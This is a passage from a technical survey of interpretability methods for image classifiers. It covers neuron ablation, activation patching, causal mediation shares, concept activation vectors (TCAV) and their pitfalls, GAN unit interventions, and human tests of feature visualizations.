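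With 365 classes, almost any change to a network will hurt at least one of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation that earlier work used to test Network Dissection. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a neuron did, so the large drops from removing neurons are not just a result of picking the worst of many classes.

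The study also confirmed the earlier finding about selectivity. Removing highly selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less than removing other neurons, but did more damage to the worst-affected class. Removing neurons that closely matched a concept, as measured by IoU, also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, though this association was weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that concept neurons contribute to many classes, which makes sense for a concept like a bed.

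They then tried to predict which class each neuron's removal would hurt most. They fitted a simple model to the neurons of three AlexNets, using each neuron's IoU with every concept, and tested it on two other AlexNets. It was right for 38.7% of the neurons, while picking one of 365 classes at random would be right 0.3% of the time. Knowing what a neuron responds to therefore helps considerably in predicting which decisions depend on it, but the prediction was wrong for most neurons. Predictions from class selectivity were right for 38.1%, a difference of about three neurons out of 512.

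### Twenty neurons for one class

In 2020, Bau and colleagues asked how many neurons a class depends on. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier, one at a time, and ranked the units by how much their removal hurt recognition of a given class. For "ski resort", the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When all four were removed together, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows what happened when they removed or kept the top 20.

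| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (guessing gives 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network is 31.4 percentage points more accurate than guessing at recognising ski resorts. This margin falls to 27.7 points when only the 20 most important units for that class are kept, and to 3.5 points when only those 20 are removed. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for each class left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

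Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on separate ones, so the drop does not come from units that looked important by luck. But they selected the units by their effect on "ski resort", not by their labels, so it is no surprise that removing them hurts "ski resort". The small number of units needed is more informative, because it shows that the network relies on a small part of the layer to recognize each class.

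The experiment is weaker evidence that the network relies on snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers looked up those labels after selecting the units by rank, and many other labels would have seemed just as reasonable. If the top units had detected sky, people, fences and roads, a reader could easily have explained why each matters for ski resorts. To test whether the network relies on snow, researchers would have to select the units labelled "snow" before knowing their effects, remove them, and measure which classes the network then recognizes less accurately.

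In another part of the study, Bau and colleagues chose units by label in a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked its units by IoU with trees and removed the top 20. The area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%, and the buildings did not change. This result links the label directly to the effect, but in a generator, where units help draw trees rather than detect them. For the classifier, the closest evidence is that units among the four most important for many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none.

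### Training networks to do without selective neurons

Ablation tests a finished network, which learned to work with all of its neurons in place. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training. Ordinary training minimises a measure of classification error, and they added a second term:

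training loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises the network for having class-selective neurons, and a positive α rewards it. The table shows the effects of reducing selectivity in three networks. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network | Images | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
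| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy, and a strong one cut it from 52% to about 25%.

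A network could avoid the penalty by shifting its selectivity from single neurons to weighted combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply shifted their selectivity to combinations.

These experiments show that a classifier can work well with few class-selective neurons, but not that an ordinary classifier makes no use of the ones it has, because training with the penalty produces a different network. The penalty also applies to class selectivity, not concepts. A neuron that responds to beds in bedrooms, hostels and hospitals is less class-selective than one that responds only to bedrooms, so the penalty affects it less.

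Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they followed a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet (an epoch is one pass through all the training images). Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

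The early rise in selectivity was useful. Strongly penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training clearly lowered accuracy, but when the penalty began after the first epoch or later, the network did almost as well as without it. Ranadive and colleagues think the selective neurons in these layers are mostly remnants of a crude early strategy, although they do not know how that strategy helps the rest of training.

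In the trained network, they removed neurons cumulatively, starting with the most selective, and compared this with removing them in random order. Removing the selective neurons first did less damage than the random order in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers. The late-layer result is the most relevant to concept neurons because researchers find most object detectors there. By contrast, Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and found no relation between selectivity and damage in late layers. One possible reason for the difference is that late layers contain several neurons that perform the same function.

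### Neurons that can replace each other

Suppose a classifier has the two stripe neurons A and B from the zebra example, but computes

stripe score = max(A, B).

Suppose the classifier's stripe score is max(A, B), and neurons A and B both output 1 on a striped image. The score is 1, and it stays at 1 if we remove either neuron alone, since max(0, 1) = max(1, 0) = 1. Someone who removes one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. But removing both lowers the score to 0, and the classifier can no longer recognise stripes. Removing a neuron that the classifier never uses would also leave the score at 1, so we have to remove A and B together to distinguish A from an unused neuron.

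Leavitt and Morcos cite this kind of redundancy as a reason to distrust ablations of single neurons. They point to a 2018 study by Amjad and others, in which selective neurons seemed unimportant when removed one at a time, but removing them in groups suggested that selectivity helps.

Testing every group is impossible. A layer with 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 2.8 billion groups of four. Ranking units by their separate effects, as Bau and colleagues did, doesn't help, because A and B would both rank last. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which removes units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal does the most damage. Removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. But a greedy search can also miss A and B, since removing either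 one first has no effect. Labels help here, because a researcher who sees that both neurons are labeled "stripes" knows to remove them together.

A network can also compensate through parts that were inactive before the ablation. Suppose another stripe neuron, S, adds to the score only when A is silent:

score = A + max(0, S − A).

With stripes, A and S are both 1, so the score is 1 + 0 = 1, all from A. Removing A leaves the score at 0 + 1 = 1, so the ablation suggests that A contributed nothing, although it supplied the whole score in the intact network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from language models. After researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between words), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

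Training affects how well a network can compensate for a removed unit. Dropout switches off random units at each training step so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing a unit there did far less damage to any single class, and far fewer units in that layer matched a concept. But removing units from the preceding layer now did more damage than before. Someone who tested only the last layer would have concluded that the network no longer relied on specialised units.

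Bau and colleagues note that engineers can delete many units from a network and regain its overall accuracy by training it further. They wanted to know what the existing network depends on, so they did no retraining in their own experiment.

### Activations that no photograph produces

Ablation can also make a neuron look more important than it is. Suppose neuron K outputs 11 when there are stripes and 10 when there are none, and the next layer computes

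stripe score = K − 10.

The score is 1 with stripes and 0 without. Setting K to zero makes the score −10 on every image, so the score of a striped image falls by 11 points. Only one of those points is due to stripes, and the other ten come from removing a constant that the next layer offsets. Replacing K with its average over many images would remove most of this error. If one image in ten has stripes, the average is 10.1, and the score of a striped image falls by 0.9.

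But the average can be an odd value too. A neuron that outputs 5 on 2% of images and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1, which it never outputs. Zero is the more normal value for this neuron. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons in CIFAR-10 networks to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. They did not establish why, but the reason may be that many neurons in these networks usually output zero. No single replacement value suits every neuron, so a result that holds for both zero and the average is more convincing than one that holds for only one of them.

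Even a normal value can be part of a combination that no image produces, as when B is 0 and A is 1 in the zebra example. Bau and colleagues' test, which kept only 20 of 512 units, is an extreme case. It shows that those units carry enough information to recognise ski resorts, but it put the network in a state far from any it reaches on real photographs.

Hu and colleagues cite a cautionary result from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the birds soon sing normally again. The sudden loss apparently disrupts other circuits that can work without the region once they adjust. Ablation without retraining resembles the temporary silencing, so some of the damage may occur because later layers receive unfamiliar input. Changing the photograph instead of the neuron avoids this problem, provided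 the edited photograph resembles the images the network was trained on.

### Choosing the neurons before seeing the damage

One way to make an ablation more informative is to choose the neurons by what they respond to, before measuring any effect. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and identified the units that responded significantly more to one category than to the others. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's output to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They set the units for one category at a time to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy for each class.

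Removing different groups of units impaired recognition of different classes. Across the 1,000 classes, the losses from removing one group were almost unrelated to the losses from removing another, with an average correlation of 0.02. The correlation between the face and scene groups was −0.21. Groups of units chosen by their responses therefore had distinct effects on recognition. But this doesn't show that the face units affect recognition by detecting faces, because ImageNet has no class for faces, and the researchers could not predict which classes would be affected.

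*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) chose channels by the part of an image they encode. It reconstructed a photograph of a Birman cat from each channel and ranked the channels by how much of the reconstruction lay on the cat's tail. It then removed channels from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, and in 50 random orders, and tested the network on other photographs of Birman cats. The high-ranked channels had more influence on the predictions, even though the ranking came from a single photograph.

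Removing any 20 neurons may do some harm, so it is also important to compare the result with removing random sets of neurons. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, because ablations in early layers tend to do more damage. They should also be about as active, because setting a very active neuron to zero is a bigger change than zeroing a nearly inactive one. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of language models that process audio, used both kinds of matching. For each chosen set, it drew 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. For the sets with the largest effects, it drew another 20 that also matched how often and how strongly the neurons were active. If the chosen neurons were no different from the rest, removing them would do more damage than removing any of the 20 random sets only about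 once in 21 tries.

The same study points out that when a classifier has only two classes, such as "healthy" and "ill", any set of neurons that shifts the balance between them will look specific to one class. With hundreds of classes, researchers can check whether the damage from removing neurons falls on the classes one would expect from the neurons' label.

Removing neurons is a more convincing test if researchers write down their prediction first. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos, shows how to turn a vague idea about selective neurons into such a prediction. If a network relies on single curve neurons, removing one should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should be larger for neurons that are more selective for curves. If the network relies more on curve information spread over many neurons, removing the direction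 for curves should do more damage than removing any single neuron. Either result would count against one of the two accounts.

A written prediction would also have shown that G, the grass neuron in the zebra example, does not detect stripes. If it did, removing it should lower the scores of both a striped shirt and a zebra on dry grass, but the shirt's score would not change. This check works only if the test images include stripes without grass.

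### Mattering to an output and having a given role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role, which researchers often conflate in ablation studies. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the output. Its causal role is the operation it performs in producing that output. Ablation can show that a component is relevant, but the resulting damage is usually compatible with several roles.

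The bed neuron of Zhou and colleagues is clearly relevant to "bedroom" and "youth hostel". It might detect beds, but it might also detect pillows and blankets, or small rooms with soft lighting. Any of these would explain why removing it made the classifier worse at recognizing those classes. Telling them apart requires cases where they would lead to different results. If the neuron detects beds, removing it should also affect the classification of hospital rooms but not living rooms. If it detects soft lighting, removing it is more likely to affect living rooms but not hospital rooms. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the supposed operation, then working out which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

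A neuron's strong response to something can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs the hidden parts of radar images. The model is not a classifier, but the experiment is unusually well controlled. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes the reconstruction worse. They created scenes with and without speckle, so they knew what every neuron's activation would have been without the noise.

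Thirty-six neurons responded selectively to speckle, but returning them to their noise-free values made the reconstruction slightly worse. If they had caused the damage, the reconstruction should have improved. Recovery is the share of lost accuracy that comes back, where accuracy means the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene. For these neurons, recovery was −2.5%. A different set of 64 neurons, chosen by estimating each neuron's effect on the reconstruction, gave a recovery of 44.1% on new scenes. Three random sets of 64 from the same layer gave between 0.2% and 5.1%.

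Restoring the 64 neurons might still have worked by correcting the 36 speckle neurons later in the network. To test this, Singh and Krishna restored the 64 while holding the 36 at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the speckle neurons to change. The speckle neurons may still play a role, because holding a neuron at its noisy value keeps whatever it normally contributes.

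They also tested what information the 64 neurons carry. When they gave the neurons noise-free activations from a different scene, keeping the size of the change the same, the reconstruction got worse, with a recovery of −20.2%. The improvement therefore depended on information about the particular scene, not just on the size of the change. This is much better evidence that the neurons play a role than an ablation alone could provide.

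However, the result applied to only one task. When Singh and Krishna trained a simple classifier on the same model to recognise types of land cover, restoring the 64 neurons brought no clear improvement, although restoring their entire layer recovered about 22% of the performance lost to the noise.

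## Changing the concept in the image and tracing the effect to the decision

Ablation can show that a class score depends on a neuron's activation, but not that the labelled concept caused that activation. Changing the photograph can partly test whether it did. Suppose an editor turns a zebra on dry grass into a plain horse on the same grass. The grass neuron G stays as active as before, so it can't be a stripe detector, even though ablating it lowers the zebra score.

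Editing the image has the opposite weakness. If the score falls when the stripes are removed, the classifier depends on the stripes or on something else the edit changed. But the fall doesn't show which neurons carried the effect, so researchers combine the two methods.

### Total and indirect effects

Let *x* be the original photograph and *x′* the same photograph without the concept. As before, a(x) is the concept neuron's activation, r(x) contains the activations of the other neurons in its layer, and g is the computation after that layer, which here outputs the probability of one class.

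total effect = g(a(x), r(x)) − g(a(x′), r(x′))

indirect effect through the neuron = g(a(x), r(x)) − g(a(x′), r(x))

Measuring the total effect takes two ordinary runs of the classifier, on the original and edited photographs. The indirect effect also requires a third run, on the original photograph, with the neuron's activation replaced by its activation from the edited photograph. Replacing activations in one run with activations from another is called activation patching.

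Suppose the probability of "zebra" is 0.90 for the original photograph and 0.40 after the stripes are removed. The total effect is 0.50. If changing only the neuron lowers the probability to 0.85, the indirect effect is 0.05, so by this measure the neuron accounts for a tenth of the total effect.

That share depends on the scale. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the total effect is 2.60 and the neuron accounts for 0.46 of it, or 18%. Both figures are correct, but a study that reports such shares should name its scale.

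The indirect effect is zero if the edit leaves the neuron unchanged or if the output doesn't depend on the neuron, so it tests both of Freiesleben's conditions, coactivation and functional role, in one measurement. It also avoids the problem with ablating neuron K in the previous section, which lowered the score by 11 points even though only one of them was due to stripes. Patching in K's value from the stripeless photograph lowers the score by only that one point.

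The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and others applied it to gender bias in language models in 2020. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) computes the same effects for entire layers to help reduce biased predictions.

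Patching still combines a(x′) with r(x), and perhaps no photograph produces that combination. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also objects that setting a single neuron by hand reveals a link to every later neuron, and so merely reproduces the network's wiring. The paper instead changes the input and runs the network untouched. The network then reaches every state by itself, but all the neurons change together, so it is harder to isolate one neuron's contribution.

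### Why the shares need not add up

The shares measured for individual neurons may not add up to the whole effect, as the table shows with three made-up classifiers. In each, neurons A and B both output 1 with stripes and 0 without. The classifiers combine these outputs in different ways, but removing the stripes always lowers the score from 1 to 0.

| Stripe score | Score if only A changes | Score if only B changes | Share of A | Share of B |
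|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| A × B | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the score is the maximum of the two neurons, either can replace the other, so both shares are zero. If it is their product, both neurons are necessary, so each is credited with the full effect and the shares add up to 200%.

Two neurons' shares of an effect can also overlap when one neuron feeds the other. *InversionView* (2024) describes a model trained to count characters in a text. Once either of two activations in the model was patched, patching the other had almost no effect. The earlier activation affected the output only through the later one, so adding their separate effects would count the same path twice.

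Other definitions do make the parts add up. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) draws on one by Vansteelandt and Daniel, which gives the part of the effect that arises from the intermediate variables' dependence on each other a term of its own. Shares also add up in the layer just before the output, where a class score is a plain weighted sum. If neuron *j* has weight wⱼ, the edit changes the score by exactly

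w₁(a₁(x) − a₁(x′)) + w₂(a₂(x) − a₂(x′)) + …

and each term belongs to one neuron. This holds for scores but not for probabilities. In earlier layers, a share of 10% means only that changing this neuron alone reproduces a tenth of the effect.

### Editing objects out of photographs

Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to test some of the labels from LINE, their method of searching for neuron labels with generated pictures. They took photographs that strongly activated neurons in the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 scene classifier, and prompted the editing model to remove the labelled object from each. Removing a volcano brought the activation of neuron 1564 close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for neuron 549. A third neuron became less active when the editing model altered or removed a barometer.

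The image editor sometimes left part of the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the scene, so a person had to inspect the results. For neuron 489, activation rose after one of six edits. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the original, which could artificially lower activations. If an activation doesn't drop, then, either the label or the edit could be wrong, and if it does drop, the editing itself may be the cause. A useful control would be to remove a different object of similar size from the same photograph with the same editor. For neurons that respond to the absence of a concept, the test would have to add the concept instead.

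Even with perfect edits, this experiment would show only that the concept affects the neuron's activation, not that the neuron affects the decision, because it doesn't measure the class scores. In this layer, the neuron's contribution to each class score is just its activation multiplied by its weight for that class.

To measure how much a classifier relies on a concept in general, researchers can average the total effect over many images. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, point out that this requires either highly controllable data or very accurate image generators, which may not be available. Editing models have since made these experiments much easier to run, but LINE's failed edits show that accuracy is still a problem.

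### Testing a whole explanation by swapping activations

Hesse and colleagues describe explanation as the search for a simpler causal model that people can understand and that preserves the relationships relevant to the task. "It is a zebra because it has stripes and the shape of a horse" is a small causal model of this kind, with two variables. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and others applied to neural networks in 2021, tests whether a network works like a given simple model. The researcher pairs each variable with a part of the network, swaps that part's activation between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

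One test uses a photograph of a grey horse on bare ground, which has a zebra score of 2, and a photograph of a striped shirt. If a neuron carries the stripes variable, giving it the activation it had on the shirt while the classifier processes the horse should make the classifier treat the horse as a zebra and raise the score to 5. The score does rise to 5 when neuron B is changed, but it stays at 2 when neuron A is changed because A has a weight of 0. In the classifier that uses G instead of B, changing G also leaves the score at 2, because neither photograph shows grass and so G is inactive on both.

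This one swap identifies which of the three neurons makes "zebra because of stripes" a correct explanation. The year-neuron experiment on GPT-2 XL used the same logic, and the choice of inputs matters in both. Here, a striped shirt lying on dry grass would have activated G and raised the score to 5. A failed swap is also hard to interpret in a real network, because the concept may be spread over several neurons that would have to change together.

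### Concept activation vectors

Some properties, such as a texture that covers an entire animal, are hard to edit out of a photograph without changing much else. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which needs only example images.

The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. TCAV fits a boundary between the two sets in one layer to find a direction for the concept, as described in the first section. Scaled to length 1, this direction is the concept activation vector *v*. TCAV then calculates how fast a class score changes when the activations move a tiny distance along *v*:

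S(x) = lim [g(h(x) + εv) − g(h(x))] / ε = ∇g(h(x)) · v, as ε → 0

Here h(x) is the list of the layer's activations and g turns it into the score of one class. The gradient ∇g lists how fast that score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

In the zebra classifier, the gradient for neurons A, B and H is (0, 3, 2). Striped fabrics activate A and B but not the horse neuron H, so *v* is about (0.71, 0.71, 0) and S is 3 × 0.71 ≈ 2.1. The TCAV score is 100%, which correctly indicates that stripes raise the zebra score. But TCAV does not identify B as the source of the effect, because *v* also includes A, which has no effect on the zebra score.

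Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on the image they could estimate separately. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much it relied on the image. The networks recognised cabs well without captions, and TCAV gave the image concept a high score for cabs. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept rose as the captions became less reliable.

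The TCAV paper also reports a test on a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the model did often mistake mild cases for that grade. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model made these errors because of how it used the aneurysms.

### When the concept examples share a second property

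Suppose every striped example is a zebra. The examples now differ from the random pictures in A, B and H, so *v* becomes about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Suppose also that B's weight is 0, so the classifier doesn't use stripes. S is still 2 × 0.58 ≈ 1.2, entirely because of the horse shape, and the TCAV score for stripes is 100%.

Kim and colleagues included a significance test, which repeats the procedure with many sets of random pictures, typically 500, and checks whether the scores differ consistently from 50%. This filters out meaningless directions, but it doesn't protect against a second property that the concept examples share, because those examples stay the same in every repetition.

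*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes to demonstrate the problem. One network learned from images in which colour and shape were unrelated, and another from images in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores only for stripes and triangles. The second also had a high score for red, which is not part of the class definition.

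Nicolson and colleagues consider that score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. The network therefore probably doesn't need red, but it might still give red triangles a slightly higher score while classifying every image correctly. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the scores would show whether it does.

A concept vector can be misleading even when the examples have no second property in common, because the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose neuron 1 outputs stripes plus brightness, neuron 2 outputs brightness alone, and the class score is neuron 1 plus twice neuron 2. The best stripe detector subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, so *v* is (0.71, −0.71) and S is 0.71 − 1.41 ≈ −0.7. TCAV would therefore give stripes a negative effect on the score.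 But adding stripes to an image raises neuron 1 by 1 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged, so the score rises by 1.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports such a reversal in a VGG16. The usual vector for "wing" wrongly gave a negative result on artificial images of birds, while vectors based on how activations change when the concept is present gave the correct sign.

The result can also depend on which layer is tested. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. Tests on a late layer suggested that stripes count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard", while tests on earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes. The researchers recommend testing several layers.

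Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili object that TCAV captures only correlation. That is a fair criticism of the vector, which comes from correlations among the example images. The derivative describes how the network computes its class score, but only for very small changes. If the class score stops rising once there are enough stripes, the derivative for a typical zebra is zero, even though removing all the stripes would lower the score. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore moves the activations a larger distance along the vector and runs the later layers again. *α-TCAV* (2026) also notes that a TCAV score measures prevalence, which is how often the derivative is positive, so a concept that raises every class score by a trivial amount can still have a TCAV score of 100%.

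### Switching units on and off in an image generator

Some striking interventions on concept units come from networks that produce images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into pictures while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) forced sets of generator units on and off, and measured the effect on an object as the average area it covered with the units on minus the average area with them off.

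Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a conference-room image generator removed most of the people from its images. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room.

The effect of switching units on depended on the surroundings. In pictures of churches, setting 20 door units to the same fixed value produced doors whose size, material and style suited each building. Doing so in the sky or on a tree produced no door, so later layers must have suppressed the signal there. A unit's effect on the output therefore depends on activity in the rest of the network, even when its own activation is fixed.

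These results transfer only partly to classifiers, because a generator has the concept in its output, while a classifier has it in its input. When a researcher switches off a generator's tree units, anyone can see whether the tree has gone from the image. A classifier outputs class scores, and switching off its tree units leaves the input photograph unchanged, so the researcher has to test separately whether trees activate the units and whether the units affect the scores.

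The two kinds of network also store different information. Bau and colleagues note that a generator's layer must contain everything needed to draw the picture, while a discriminator only has to capture the differences between real and generated images. A classifier can likewise discard information that doesn't help distinguish its classes.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment similar to switching units on in a convolutional classifier. For 90 pairs of classes, the experiment multiplied the activations of eight channels associated with the second class by 30, 50 or 70. The prediction changed to the second class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random channels. Amplification this strong probably takes the network far from any state that a photograph would produce. The channels were also selected for their association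 with a class, so the result doesn't show which concepts they carry, and the effects came from groups of channels rather than single ones.

### Information that is present but unused

A classifier's layers can contain information that its output doesn't depend on, as with patients' sex in the chest X-ray models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found both this mismatch and its reverse in a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token, which every layer updates. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information for the final answer.

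Huang and Chang ran the network on an image of two objects and on a copy with one object removed, then patched single tokens from one run into the other. They also trained simple classifiers to read the total count from a token. In the middle layers, these classifiers read the count poorly from the object tokens, yet patching one of those tokens could change the network's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the classifiers could read the count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token no longer changed the answer. The count could be read accurately from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching that token had an effect only in the final layers. Tests on 20 pairs of images showed the same general pattern.

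After the last layer, the object tokens can't affect the answer, which comes from the CLS token alone. The finding is more informative for the layers just before that, but patching one token at a time could still miss information that the network takes from several tokens at once. For example, if the network computes max(A, B), changing A alone may not change the result.

A particle physics model shows that information one output doesn't use can be important to another. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They used a sparse autoencoder to find units that matched physical concepts, then tested the units on new data and checked whether similar properties could explain the match. One unit responded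 to bright recordings with little noise and distinguished them from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91.

Setting this unit to zero increased the error in the estimated direction by only 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated units (0.024 degrees). Replacing all the activations in the layer with their averages moved the estimate by 56.4 degrees. Another unit had failed the tests for a concept detector, but setting it to zero increased the error by 15.0 degrees on bright, clean recordings. Examining only the units with trustworthy labels would have missed it.

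Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same frozen activations to predict the size of the error in the direction. This output did depend on the unit for bright, clean recordings. Whether a model "uses" a concept therefore depends on which output is meant. The information that the first output didn't use may have been left over from earlier training, in which the network had to predict the total amount of light.

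### A cue that spreads through the network

Information can also move away from where it entered. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two collections of images with misleading cues. In one, the land or water background usually matches the type of bird. In the other, the scene and a nearby object usually match the type of car. They made a version of each image without the cue and kept the pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the class score.

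They then processed the original image but, at one layer, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. They divided the resulting drop in the class score by the drop from removing the cue from the image. This ratio is calculated like the neuron's share above, but for all channels in a region of the image. A value of 1 means that replacing the region's activations undoes the cue's entire effect, and 0 means that it undoes none.

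In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and the images, the ratio fell below a set threshold and stayed there for several layers. This typically happened 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had already begun to spread beyond the cue's location, and the changed activations elsewhere were enough to sustain the cue's effect on the score.

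The paper's subtitle says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". These cues are present in the photograph and are removed only from the activations at one location, partway through processing. Patching only the part of a concept neuron's activation map that lies over the object can therefore make the neuron's indirect effect look too small. Researchers should replace the whole map, especially in late layers.

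## What people can predict from pictures of a neuron's preferred input

The experiments in the previous section measured how a neuron's activation changes when a photograph is edited. Someone who understands what the neuron responds to should be able to predict that change. People usually try to learn this by looking at pictures that strongly activate the neuron, and since 2020 several experiments have measured how much such pictures help.

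### Real photographs and synthetic images

The simplest method is to look at the photographs that activate the neuron most. The alternative is feature visualization, the technique that produced the images of cats and cars for neuron 55. It searches for the image *x*\* with the highest possible activation:

x\* = arg max a(x)

Without further constraints, the resulting image still looks like the random noise the search starts from, so the methods add rules that favour smoother images or images that keep activating the neuron when shifted or rotated.

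Supporters of synthetic images argue that they separate the features that activate a neuron from those that merely accompany them. Dog eyes nearly always appear on dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a neuron responds to, but the search that generates a synthetic image should add only what raises the activation. Critics reply that people chose the search's extra rules to make the images look good, and that these rules partly determine what the images show.

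The early methods were tuned to InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) and often give repetitive patterns on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves and adjusts only their positions. It keeps the strength of each wave fixed so that the result stays close to natural images.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with a search for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs that activate the neuron. The paper reports that people find the resulting images easier to understand. But imitating photographs can reintroduce features that merely occur alongside what the neuron detects. If a neuron detects beaks, grass may still activate many earlier channels in its photographs, because birds often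 stand on grass. The method therefore weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so the quality of the image depends on that estimate.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test how well people predict activations inside a network. Participants saw example images that activate an InceptionV1 neuron most and least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ten people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs. They also answered faster and more confidently when the examples were photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants.

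This test was easy by design, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's activations. It also didn't address the main argument for synthetic images, because a person who wrongly believes an eye neuron detects dog faces will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a truck.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

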